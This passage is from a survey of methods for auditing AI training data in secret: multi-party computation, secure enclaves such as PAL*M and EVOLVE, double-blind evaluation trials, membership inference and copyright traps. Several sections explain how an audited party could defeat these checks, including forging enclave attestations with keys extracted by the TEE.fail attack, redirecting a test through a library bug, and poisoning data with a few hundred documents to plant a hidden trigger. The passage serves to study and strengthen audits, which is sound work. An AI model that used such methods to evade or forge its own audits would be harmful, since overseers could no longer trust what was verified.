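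This method makes no false accepts or rejects, provided the servers follow the protocol and do not collude. If they collude, they can read the whole training set. Duddu and colleagues rely on data protection law to prevent this.

Checking the proportion took less than two seconds and 0.01 GB of communication. Training took 18 to 35 minutes and 229 to 1,438 GB, although the census models have only three small hidden layers. The classifier needs less computation when an auditor has many developers to check, because the auditor trains its 1,000 small models only once for each kind of data. That training took 50 to 173 minutes on one graphics processor.

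Duddu and colleagues therefore combine the two methods. If the auditor sets the false accept rate at 5%, a rejected developer can ask for the MPC check. If the auditor sets the false reject rate at 5%, it runs the MPC check on a random selection of the developers that passed. The number of MPC checks this avoids depends on the target. With a target of 50% women in the census data, 87% of honest developers would still need one.

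### Tracing a bad prediction to its data

Some problems come to light only after a model is in use. For example, a customer might complain a year after a bank's model turned down their loan for no apparent reason. By then the servers that trained the model are being used for other work, and a data owner could give investigators a cleaned-up dataset instead of the original. Lycklama and colleagues built their system, Arc, to prevent this substitution.

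1. Before training, each data owner commits to its dataset, and the servers check the commitment against the shares. After training, the servers commit to the model and sign all the commitments. The data owners sign them too.
2. With each prediction, the customer gets a receipt, which contains these commitments and signatures and new ones for the question and the answer.
3. To start an audit, the customer submits the receipt. The owners of the data and the model enter them again as shares, and the servers check both against the receipt.
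4. If everything matches, the servers run the audit function. If something doesn't match, the protocol identifies who submitted it.

The receipt is 496 bytes after training and 720 bytes after a prediction, regardless of model or dataset size. Cerebro, an earlier MPC platform with an audit mode, makes a separate commitment to every number, which would need 11 GB for Arc's largest test model. Cerebro also audits the parties' datasets separately rather than together.

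Arc can use two methods to find the data behind a bad prediction. The first gives every training record a score. The servers run each record through the model, take the numbers from its last layer before the output, and sort the records by how close these numbers are to those for the disputed case. A record scores higher if it is close and its label agrees with the prediction. Suppose the model predicted a default, and the three training records, from nearest to farthest, have the labels "defaulted", "repaid" and "defaulted". If only the nearest record counts as a neighbour, their scores are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3, so the first record deserves the closest look.

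These scores reveal something about individual records. The second method, from the same group's earlier *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*, identifies only the data owner. For each owner, the servers briefly retrain a copy of the model to forget that owner's data. If forgetting one owner's data makes the bad prediction much weaker, that owner is the suspect.

Lycklama and colleagues measured the time and storage that Arc needs, but not how often these methods trace a bad prediction to the right source. Somebody also has to notice the bad prediction first, and a hidden trigger may stay unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

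The checks themselves add little to the time that training in MPC takes. In the table, the last two columns assume semi-honest servers.

| Model | Training, semi-honest servers | Training, malicious servers | Added by Arc | Added by Cerebro's method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression, 3,000 parameters | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 seconds | 10 minutes |
| LeNet, 431,000 parameters | 2 hours | 15 hours | 1.3 minutes | 23 hours |
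| AlexNet variant, 3.9 million parameters | 15 hours | 5.3 days | 4 minutes | 1.1 weeks |
| BERT, 85 million parameters | 5.4 days | 4.2 weeks | 11 minutes | 16 weeks |

Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated from shorter runs to get the times for malicious servers and for BERT, a 2018 language model. The BERT run was a single pass over 2,500 text samples. All these times are for servers on a fast local network. Training the AlexNet variant on malicious servers would take 49 weeks with the delays of a long-distance connection.

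### What an auditor can verify from a small sample

MPC and zero-knowledge proofs process every record. A branch of theoretical computer science studies audits in which the auditor sees only a few random records and gets help from a developer who knows the whole dataset but may lie. Chiesa and Gur started this line of work in 2018.

The theory treats a dataset as a distribution over k kinds of record. An auditor working alone needs a sample nearly as large as k to estimate how many kinds occur in the data, or how far the data is from an even spread across kinds. With the developer's help, about √k records are enough, which is roughly 1,000 when k is one million, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Herman and Rothblum proved this in 2022, and *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) calls the result remarkable. Their protocol requires the auditor to keep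 some random choices secret from the developer. A later protocol by Herman makes those choices public and needs about k^(2/3) records, or 10,000 for the same k.

Chiesa and Gur had already shown that an auditor needs about √k records to verify that data is spread evenly over k kinds, however much help it gets. Whether the data covers all of a million kinds or only a random half of them, an auditor who samples far fewer than 1,000 records will probably see no kind twice. A developer whose data covers only half can therefore answer every question as if it covered them all evenly, and the auditor can't detect the lie.

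Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2025) found in *Verification of Statistical Properties* that it is far easier to verify that data is unevenly spread across kinds of record than that it is evenly spread. To verify unevenness, the auditor needs only a fixed number of records, even if there are billions of kinds.

1. The auditor secretly flips a coin. On heads, it draws a random record from the data and notes its kind. On tails, it picks a kind at random from the full list.
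2. It sends the kind to the developer, who has to guess how the coin fell.
3. They repeat this many times, and the auditor counts the correct guesses.

Suppose there are four kinds of data, and one makes up 70% of the dataset. A developer who guesses heads whenever it receives that kind, and tails otherwise, is right 72.5% of the time. If the four kinds are equally common, the coin has no effect on what the developer receives, so every strategy is right half the time. An auditor who requires at least 65 correct guesses out of 100 would pass a developer with the uneven dataset about 96% of the time and one with the even dataset about 0.2% of the time.

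The same idea works for showing that data differs from any known reference distribution, which suits a seller who wants to prove that a dataset contains unusual patterns. But auditors usually want proof that the data matches a required distribution, and the √k limit still applies to that. They also need a trustworthy way to draw the records. They could open random positions in a committed dataset, but this discloses the records at those positions. Canonne and colleagues object that a developer who did this for many auditors would gradually give away much of its data.

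### Language models and rare records

Training a modern language model in MPC is far from practical, since an 85-million-parameter model takes days to process 2,500 texts. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) excludes MPC from its near-term design even for running a language model, because the communication required grows too quickly with model size.

Testing the data alone is much more practical. HOLMES took 0.35 milliseconds per record for all its tests on the telemarketing data. At that rate, a billion documents, each with 21 attributes such as language, source and date, would take about four days. But if the developer trained the model elsewhere, the auditor would still need separate evidence that the training used the same data.

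An auditor using MPC also has to know what to test for. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (Liao, Li and Nadkarni, 2024) describes a skin cancer model that treated rulers as a sign of melanoma because most of its training photographs of malignant growths included one. A person looking through the photographs might have spotted this. Under MPC nobody can look at them, so the problem stays hidden unless someone already suspects the rulers and tests for them.

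Tests of a dataset's overall make-up are especially poor at finding rare records. Chang and colleagues measured how much of a simulated dataset a cheat could alter before the data failed their tests. They changed one value at a time by the smallest possible step. The data failed the χ² tests only after about 5% of the values had changed, and the tests that compare averages after about 10%. In a billion documents, 5% is 50 million, far more than the 250 that can plant a hidden trigger.

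A more sensitive test would not solve this, because chance variation would hide the poisoned documents, just as a classifier's false alarms hide rare ones. If 1% of web documents are about computer security, a random billion would contain about 10 million of them, give or take about 3,000, and 250 poisoned ones would not stand out. The auditor would do better to have the servers count the documents that contain the trigger itself, because even a few matches would be noticeable, but the auditor would have to know the trigger.

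## Audits inside secure hardware enclaves

Zero-knowledge proofs and multi-party computation take far more computation than the work they protect, so neither can yet cover the training of a large language model. An enclave runs ordinary programs at close to normal speed, but both sides have to trust the hardware. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and signs an attestation, a statement about which program is running.

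Older enclaves protect a single program, while newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. NVIDIA's H100 GPU can work with such a machine, which makes it possible to train a language model inside the protected area.

### One audit, step by step

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain how an enclave can protect two parties from each other. Suppose the developer with four records and the auditor with 100 maths questions both want to keep their material secret. An audit could go as follows.

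1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program. It checks the records against the developer's commitment, R, counts the records that contain any of the questions word for word, and outputs only the count. Each side reads the source code, builds the program from it and notes the hash of the result.
2. One side starts the enclave. Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the audit program, hashes the next layer before starting it. The enclave also creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the enclave can decrypt it.
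3. Each side sends the enclave a new random number and receives an attestation, which contains the software hashes, the public key and the random number. The signature depends on secrets that the chip maker burned into the processor.
4. Each side checks that the chip maker has certified the signing key, that the random number is its own, and that the hashes match those from step 1. The random number rules out an old attestation.
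5. The developer encrypts the records with the enclave's public key and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the questions.
6. The program runs and outputs the count, along with an attestation that ties it to R and to a hash of the questions. The enclave then shuts down, and the processor destroys the key that encrypted its memory.

If the forum post copies question 17 word for word, the auditor receives a count of 1 without seeing the post, and the developer never sees the questions. Private set intersection offers similar secrecy for exact matches, but an enclave can run any program, including a classifier that looks for paraphrases.

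### Whom both sides have to trust

The chip maker could certify a fake chip or leak the keys it uses for certification. It also writes the processor's lowest layers of software, which are closed source, so outsiders can't rebuild and check them. Trask and colleagues consider this risk limited because every customer gets the same version, so the machine's operator can't target one victim. The attestation also depends on the version number, so an auditor can refuse versions with known faults.

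Both sides depend on the people who review the code. An attestation identifies the program that ran but does not show that the program is correct. If a bug makes the program skip the last record, the enclave will sign the wrong count. Trask and colleagues require reproducible builds, meaning that the same source code always produces the same file. Anyone can then rebuild the software and compare hashes, so a single honest person can expose a substituted program.

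Review is harder when one side wants to hide part of its code. Trask and colleagues let each side black out the secret parts. Software in the enclave checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This prevents leaks, but hidden code for cleaning the data could still delete the forum post before the count, using only approved functions. An auditor should therefore insist on reading all code that runs before the test.

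Finally, whoever has physical access to the machine can always switch the enclave off. They are not supposed to be able to read or change what is inside unless they collude with the chip maker.

### Laminator

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, who had earlier tried to infer the proportion of women in a dataset from a model's weights, used enclaves in *Laminator* (2024). A short Python program hashes its inputs, performs a computation, hashes the outputs and has the processor sign all the hashes, producing an attestation. One enclave can measure the proportion of women in a dataset, and another can train a model on the same data. If the dataset's hash is the same in both attestations, the model was trained on the data that was measured.

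Laminator's hashing and signing added 1.4 seconds to a training run of nearly 11 hours, and at most about 2% to the running time of a test of the data's make-up. But Laminator ran on Intel's older SGX enclaves, without a GPU. The largest dataset was 100 MB, and the largest model had 14.7 million parameters.

### Hashing data that does not fit in memory

Language model datasets are often too large for the enclave's memory. Training software usually leaves such a dataset on disk and reads each record as needed. The enclave does not protect the disk, so a developer who controls the machine could supply clean files while the program computes the hash, then swap in different ones for training.

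Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, prevent this by hashing each record at the moment the training program reads it. Training reads the records in random order, however, and an ordinary hash of the whole sequence would be different for every order. PAL\*M therefore uses a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order:

MSH = h(x₁ ‖ 1) × h(x₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(xₙ ‖ n) mod q

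Here x₁ to xₙ are the records, each joined to its position number. h is a hash function whose output is treated as a number, and q is a large prime. "Mod q" means the remainder after division by q.

Suppose q is 101 and the hashes of the four records are 17, 45, 8 and 62. Their product is 379,440, which leaves a remainder of 84 when divided by q. Multiplying them in any other order also gives 84. If the developer replaces the third record, the forum post, with a harmless text whose hash is 9, the remainder becomes 44, and the auditor can see that the data has changed. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different dataset that gives the same result with a prime that large. The program only has to store the running product, so it needs almost no memory.

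The position numbers prevent the developer from reordering the records undetected. Without them, the developer could supply record 3 when the program asks for record 1, and vice versa. The product would not change, but the developer would control the order in which the model sees the data, which can affect its behaviour. With position numbers, the program would multiply by h(x₃ ‖ 1) instead of h(x₁ ‖ 1), which would change the product.

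The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once. For a program that reads part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, which takes more work per record.

An auditor may already hold an ordinary hash of the dataset, which can't be compared directly with a multiset hash. PAL\*M can read the data once, compute both hashes and sign a statement that they belong to the same dataset.

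### Linking the processor, the GPU and the stages of training

In PAL\*M, an Intel TDX virtual machine controls an H100 GPU, and each chip provides its own evidence. The GPU signs a token that covers its firmware and security settings. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on encryption keys when the machine starts, which ties all their later communication to that GPU. PAL\*M includes the GPU's token in the evidence for each task, along with hashes of the inputs and outputs. If the developer attached an ordinary GPU, the token would be missing and the auditor would reject the result.

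Each attestation covers one task, and matching hashes link the tasks into a chain.

| Task | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Test the data | Dataset A | Test result |
| Prepare the data | Dataset A | Dataset B |
| Train | Dataset B, model design, settings | Model M |
| Fine-tune | Model M, dataset C, settings | Model N |
| Answer a question | Model N, question | Answer |

The auditor checks that dataset A has the same hash in the first two rows, that dataset B has the same hash in the next two, and so on. If they match, the chain shows that the answer came from a model trained on data that went through the test. Dataset C needs its own test. If a developer fine-tunes somebody else's model that has no attestation, the chain covers only the fine-tuning.

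The last row helps against a developer who trains the model further after the audit. If users receive an attestation with their answers, they can check that the answers come from the audited model.

PAL\*M's built-in data test computes how an attribute, such as word length, is distributed across the dataset. Developers can add other tests as scripts, so a search for copied maths questions would fit into the same chain.

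### What PAL\*M costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues ran PAL\*M on a server with one H100 GPU. Their main dataset was BookCorpus, text from unpublished novels divided into 74 million records. They compared running times against the same protected machine without PAL\*M's hashing and signing, so the figures exclude the enclave's own overhead. Trask and colleagues put that overhead below 5% for GPU enclaves.

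| Task | Data kept | Minutes without PAL\*M | Minutes with PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attribute distribution, BookCorpus | In memory | 339.09 | 339.16 | 0.02% |
| Attribute distribution, BookCorpus | On disk | 331.73 | 576.97 | 74% |
| Training GPT-2, 124 million parameters | In memory | 401.60 | 401.65 | 0.01% |
| Training GPT-2, 124 million parameters | On disk | 401.20 | 425.03 | 5.9% |
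| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | On disk | 258.07 | 261.74 | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 on MMLU | On disk | 7.80 | 8.78 | 13% |

The paper reports smaller percentages because it divides the extra time by the total time with PAL\*M, so the 74% becomes 42.5%. Its headline figure is an overhead below 11% for common operations, though two of its results are slightly higher, at 11.2% for the MMLU test and 11.4% for a chat of 50 questions.

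Hashing from disk takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record, regardless of the record's length or what the program does with it. Computing the attribute distribution took 3.75 milliseconds per record, so hashing added a lot of time. For training, Chantasantitam and colleagues joined the text into about 572,000 longer sequences that each took 43 milliseconds to process, so hashing added relatively little time.

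Hashing a billion documents at 2.5 milliseconds each would take one processor core 29 days, or 32 cores about a day if the work divides evenly. A developer can reuse the attested result of a data test for every model it later trains on the same dataset. In one test, a different multiset hash based on elliptic curves cut the hashing time by 47%. This hash's running time varies with the content of each record, which could reveal something about private data, so Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend it only for public datasets. For private datasets, they point to elliptic-curve versions without this flaw.

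These results are far more practical than those for zero-knowledge proofs, but the experiments were small. Only the small GPT-2 was trained from scratch. The three larger models, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, were only fine-tuned, using LoRA on 52,000 examples. Every run used a single GPU. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of GPUs, a case Chantasantitam and colleagues leave to future work.

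The paper also models the protocol in Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols for possible attacks. The analysis confirmed that a developer who controls the rest of the machine cannot forge or reuse an attestation unnoticed. The proof assumes that the chips work as specified, and the paper does not cover physical attacks.

### What happens after the program loads

PAL\*M's evidence covers the software that was loaded, the inputs and the outputs, but not what the software did while it ran. Suppose an enclave contains two tests, one for maths questions and one for abuse images, and the auditor requests the maths test. The developer has hidden bytes in one record that exploit a bug in the software library and make the program jump to the abuse-image test, which finds nothing and writes 0 as the result. The attestation would look correct because the enclave did load the agreed software.

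The same research group addresses this gap with a system called EVOLVE, described in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026). The paper notes that bugs of this kind are common in widely used machine learning libraries such as PyTorch.

1. Before the audit, a compiler rewrites the program. Nearly every write to memory, and every jump to a function chosen while the program runs, now goes through a monitor in the virtual machine's firmware.
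2. When the auditor requests a test, the monitor notes which part of the code belongs to it.
3. During the test, the monitor blocks any attempt to change the input or the monitor's own records. It also stops code outside the requested test from writing the result.
4. The monitor keeps four flags, which show whether the test started, whether it finished, whether all writes were allowed and whether all jumps were allowed. The processor signs them together with the input and the result, and the auditor accepts the result only if all four flags are 1.

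In the example, the jump to the abuse-image test would set a flag to 0. But the monitor does not check whether the requested test works correctly, so if the hidden bytes made the maths test itself write a 0, all four flags would still be 1.

The prototype runs only small classifiers on an ordinary processor. On average, requests took 1.07 times as long as usual for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. EVOLVE cannot monitor what a GPU writes to its own memory, so it does not yet work for the language models that PAL\*M covers.

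### Physical attacks on the chips

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack that requires physical access to the server (SecurityWeek). Using equipment that costs less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP (The Hacker News, 2025). In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations, taken from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. With such keys, an attacker can also get around NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads without any enclave.

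TEE.fail works on servers with DDR5 memory, the current standard. Two attacks published a few weeks earlier, Battering RAM and WireTap, target servers with the older DDR4. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations for TEE.fail.

How much this matters depends on who owns the machine. Chip makers designed enclaves to protect customers from the company that rents them a computer, and a large cloud company has little to gain from attacking its own customers. But a developer under audit may have a lot to gain, and if the audit runs on its own hardware, it can take a server apart in private and extract the attestation key. It can then forge a signed report that the agreed program found 0 matches in the dataset with commitment R, and every check in step 4 of the audit would succeed. Requiring the latest software would not help, since the extracted keys came from fully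 updated machines.

Putting the machine in the auditor's building reverses the risk, because a dishonest auditor could then extract the training data. A neutral third party could host it instead, which would require the same trust as Shavit's sealed data centre.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the same audit on enclaves from several makers, so that forging a result would require breaking all of them. But breaking any one of them would be enough to leak the data. The suggestion also offers little protection against a developer with the TEE.fail equipment, which worked on both Intel and AMD chips.

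### Trials so far

The main enclave trials have tested models rather than training data.

In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working with data one can't see, tried out an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud. They replaced their secrets with public stand-ins, using the old model GPT-2 instead of an Anthropic model and five rows of a biology dataset instead of the institute's questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds. The participants spent the rest of the time writing the test and getting everyone to approve it.

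*Attestable Audits* describes a prototype that runs safety benchmarks on a model and publishes the attested scores in a public log. Users can later check that their answers come from the model that earned those scores. Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor outside an enclave, and $0.12 on a GPU. Running without a GPU thus raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave more than doubled it again. They expect a version with a protected GPU to be much cheaper.

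The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outside organisations tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without showing Google their questions or seeing the model's weights. One set of questions came from the private part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute wrote another set, about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

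The enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so the model's developer also had physical access to the machine. Trask and colleagues' guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding. Since the TEE.fail attack, the evaluators also have to assume that the provider will not attack the chips on its own.

Governments are interested in the approach. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations where data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. Outside AI, the Government Digital Service (2025) describes a British pilot in which an enclave adds up statistics from two sites without showing either site the other's figures.

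OpenMined has also helped an outside evaluator search hidden training data, in a trial with the research group EleutherAI that relied on human review. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes the procedure. The evaluator wrote a search program using made-up records in the same format as the real ones. EleutherAI read and approved the program, ran it on more than 200,000 documents and checked the results before releasing a summary.

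The program searched for documents about three fairly harmless biological agents that stood in for dangerous ones. It found 79% of the known documents about the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, and 79% of the documents it returned were correct. For influenza, it found 57% of the known documents, and only 21% of the results were correct. The evaluator could not read the documents to find out why, so OpenMined advises evaluators to measure a test's accuracy on other data first.

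The evaluator also had to trust EleutherAI to run the approved program on the promised data. OpenMined lists proof of this as future work. An enclave could provide that proof by checking the documents against an earlier commitment, if someone other than the developer looks after the machine.

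## Inferring what was in the data from the finished model

If a developer refuses every kind of proof, the auditor has only the finished model, but may also hold a record that it suspects the developer used, such as the forum post with the maths question. The auditor can then try membership inference, which means guessing from the model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Like Choi and colleagues' memorization scores, this relies on a model's lower loss on text it has trained on, but it doesn't require the rest of the data or the checkpoints. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried it on classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, and found that such models could be vulnerable.

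### Comparing one record with others

The simplest test starts with the model's loss on the record. A loss of 3.05 on the forum post means little by itself, because some text is easy for any model to predict. But if the auditor also tests 1,000 similar posts that the developer did not train on, and only 20 of them have a loss of 3.05 or less, this suggests that the forum post was in the training data.

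Other tests correct for text that is easy to predict. One divides the loss by the text's compressed size, another compares it with the loss of a second model, and a third uses only the words to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. All of them need the model's word probabilities, which a developer can withhold.

Researchers call a record a member if it was in the training data and a non-member if it was not. The true-positive rate is the share of members that a test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. In the example, a rule that flags every post with a loss of 3.05 or less has a false-positive rate of 2%. Lowering that threshold reduces both rates. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that the test rates a random member as more likely to be in the training data than a random non-member.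 Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

### Tests that only recognised the date

The 2% in the example is reliable only if the 1,000 comparison posts could just as easily have ended up in the training data but did not. If they are all newer than the suspect post, they will mention people and events that do not appear in the training data, and their losses will be higher for that reason alone.

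Many published evaluations made this mistake. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events since 2023. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to tell the two groups apart without using any model trained on them. One method found the latest date in each text and guessed "member" if it fell before 2023. At a false-positive rate of 5%, this identified 52.3% of the members, and a simple classifier based on word counts identified 94.7%. The best published attack, which queried the model, identified 43.2%.

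Das and colleagues beat the best published results on all eight test sets they examined. The table shows four of them.

| Test set | False-positive rate | Members found by the best attack on the model | Members found without the model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Research papers | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION image captions | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

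*Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (Meeus, Jain and Rei, 2023) introduced the attacks on books and papers, and reported accurate detection on OpenLLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Das and colleagues rebuilt both test sets, which were not public. For the papers, they guessed that a paper was in the training data whenever it cited only work from before 2022, and this produced no false positives. Even a one-month gap in dates leaves clues. Papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times more likely than papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting command for a conference with a March deadline.

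Because the test set was flawed, these results can't show whether the attacks detect membership. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, ran a more direct check. They tested a leading attack on two groups of Wikipedia pages that the Pythia models had not trained on, one older and one from after 2023. The attack still picked out the older pages as members, with an AUC of 0.7. When they compared real members with non-members from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

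### Why an accusation needs more than a low loss

An author who accuses a developer of training on their text has to show that the test they used rarely flags text the model wasn't trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is impossible for an arbitrary text and a commercial model. Measuring the false-positive rate directly would require training the model many times without the text and counting how often the test still flags it, and an outsider has neither the data nor the computing power to do that.

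Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes, but Zhang and colleagues reject each of them. Newer texts differ from older ones, as WikiMIA shows. Texts from just before and just after the developer's data cutoff are more alike, but they provide no evidence about older works. The developer may also have last collected data from a given website a year before the cutoff, in which case the site's texts from just before the cutoff were not in the training data either.

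An author could instead compare the published text with unpublished drafts, but this comparison is unfair because publishing a book changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. If a developer removes every excerpt of the books from its training data but keeps Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages, the model will still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version of the first book than to the "Leo Osborne" version.

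Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these attacks often flag examples that were not in the training data but closely resemble one that was. An accused developer could demonstrate this in court to discredit the auditor. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that for text, the distinction between members and non-members is itself unclear, because a text outside the training data may share long passages with texts inside it.

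Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model was trained on particular data. The first is a random canary, a made-up record that the owner inserts into the data before publishing it. The second is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the wording of a text. The third is verbatim extraction, in which a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long passage word for word. If the prompt has a vast number of plausible continuations, a model that never saw the passage is very unlikely to produce it exactly. A summary of a book is much weaker evidence, because the model could have learned the plot from Wikipedia.

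Courts can also use documents to establish what was in the training data, without inferring it from the model. According to *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026), the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US case about training on books, relied on documents and the company's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model.

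### How well the strongest attacks work

Weak results could simply mean that researchers have used weak attacks. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known attacks, LiRA, at a scale nobody had tried before. LiRA needs many reference models, built like the target model, about half of which trained on the record in question. It then computes

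Λ = p_in(loss) ÷ p_out(loss)

Here "loss" is the target model's loss on the record, p_in is how likely that loss would be if the model had trained on the record, and p_out is how likely it would be if the model had not. Suppose the reference models that trained on the forum post have an average loss of 3.10 on it and the others average 3.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. If the target model's loss is 3.08, Λ is about 16, which suggests that the model trained on the post.

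Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 reference models for each attack. When the target model was trained for one pass through its data, as is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The AUC did not rise steadily with model size. The model with 85 million parameters was the most exposed, and the AUC for the model with 1 billion was 0.553. Repeating the data made the attack stronger, and after ten passes the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters reached 0.797.

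An AUC near 0.7 is better than guessing, but it is poor evidence about any one record. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 records that LiRA most confidently identified as members of one model's training data and found that 287 were non-members. Half of all the candidates in this experiment were members, so a larger share of the flagged records would be non-members in a search for something rare. For many records, LiRA's classification also depended on the random order of the training data. No outside auditor could train 128 copies of a commercial model.

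The newest large comparison reaches a similar limit with bigger models and attacks that need less compute. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and public training data. They matched members and non-members in wording and, where possible, in date and quality, and dropped any non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-grams with the training data. A classifier that saw only the texts scored 0.50, no better than chance, so word choice did not distinguish members from non-members.

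Two of the 18 attacks tested shared the best average AUC, 0.68. One was the old method that divides the loss by the compressed size of the text. Its AUC rose from 0.63 on the smallest model to 0.72 on the largest, though across all the attacks the gains levelled off after 13 billion parameters. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other data. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42, far more than the 0.18 difference between the best attack and guessing.

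Fine-tuning leaves much stronger traces than pre-training. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that uses the places where a model's top prediction for the next word is wrong. Even there, the model gives the correct word a higher probability if it was trained on the text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 66.3% of the records used to fine-tune GPT-2 and 46.7% of those used to fine-tune Llama 2 7B. An auditor therefore has a much better chance of detecting a hospital's letters in a fine-tuning set than a single web page in the pre-training data.

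### Canaries and copyright traps

A random canary solves the problem of the comparison records, because the owner creates those records. Suppose a news publisher draws a nine-digit number at random and hides it in the code of an article. An auditor then measures the model's loss on that number and on 9,999 other random numbers. If the developer did not use the article, the hidden number is no more likely than any other to have a low loss. Its chance of ranking among the lowest k of N numbers is at most k/N, so a test that looks for it among the lowest 10 has a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%. This holds however the model behaves, provided nobody else copies the number.

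Getting a model to memorize the canary is harder. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tested this on CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They generated nonsense passages, inserted each into a different book up to 1,000 times, and kept similar passages out of the training data for comparison. Training went through these books twice. The table gives the AUC of the best attack.

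| Length of the trap | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Without traps, existing methods could barely detect the books, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52. Traps made of unusual text were the most effective.

An AUC of 0.748 means a trap looks more familiar than about 75% of the unused passages. One such result is weak evidence, because an unused trap would score at least that high about a quarter of the time. But a publisher with 100 articles could put a different trap in each and average the results. If the developer used none of the articles, the average would be close to 50%, give or take about 3 percentage points, so an average of 75% would be overwhelming evidence that the developer used at least some of them.

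Few novelists would accept a trap that repeats the same nonsense 1,000 times in print, but Meeus and colleagues suggest that online publishers hide traps in parts of a page that readers do not see. They confirmed that a common web crawler collects such text. A developer can remove repeated passages before training, although removing them within a document takes a lot of computation. Traps also have to be in place before the developer collects the data, so they do not help with work that is already online.

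With several canaries, an auditor can use a standard statistical test instead of a ranking. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes comparing the model's average log-probability on the canaries with its average on matched controls. The auditor makes an accusation only if the difference exceeds the threshold for a chosen false-positive rate, such as 1%. Researchers also use canaries to test developers' privacy claims.

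Watermarks spread the signal over a whole text instead. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the owner uses a language model to write or reword the text with more green words than usual. A model trained on this text becomes slightly biased toward green words. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which this bias was detected with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. To check for false alarms, *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) applies the test to a twin model trained on the same data without the watermark.

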